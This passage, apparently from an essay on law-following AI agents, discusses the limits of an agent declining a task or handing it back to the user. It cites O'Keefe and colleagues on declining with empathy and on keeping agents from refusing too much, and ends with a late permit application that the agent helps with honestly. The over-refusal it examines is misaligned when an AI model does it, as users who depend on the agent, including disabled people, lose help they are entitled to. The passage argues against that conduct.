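Handing the task back to the user also has limits. A driverless taxi may have no pedals, and a passenger with chest pain shouldn't be driving. Some users rely on an agent because a disability prevents them from doing the task themselves, so handing it back to them is the same as refusing.

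O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that an agent that declines a request could respond with empathy and try to calm the situation. They also expect people to accept law-following agents more readily if developers keep the agents from refusing too much. Someone who is late with a permit application mostly wants the permit, so the agent can fill in the rest of the form, enter the true date and draft a short letter asking the office to accept the application late. If the office refuses, the agent can look for a way to appeal or find out when the user may apply again.
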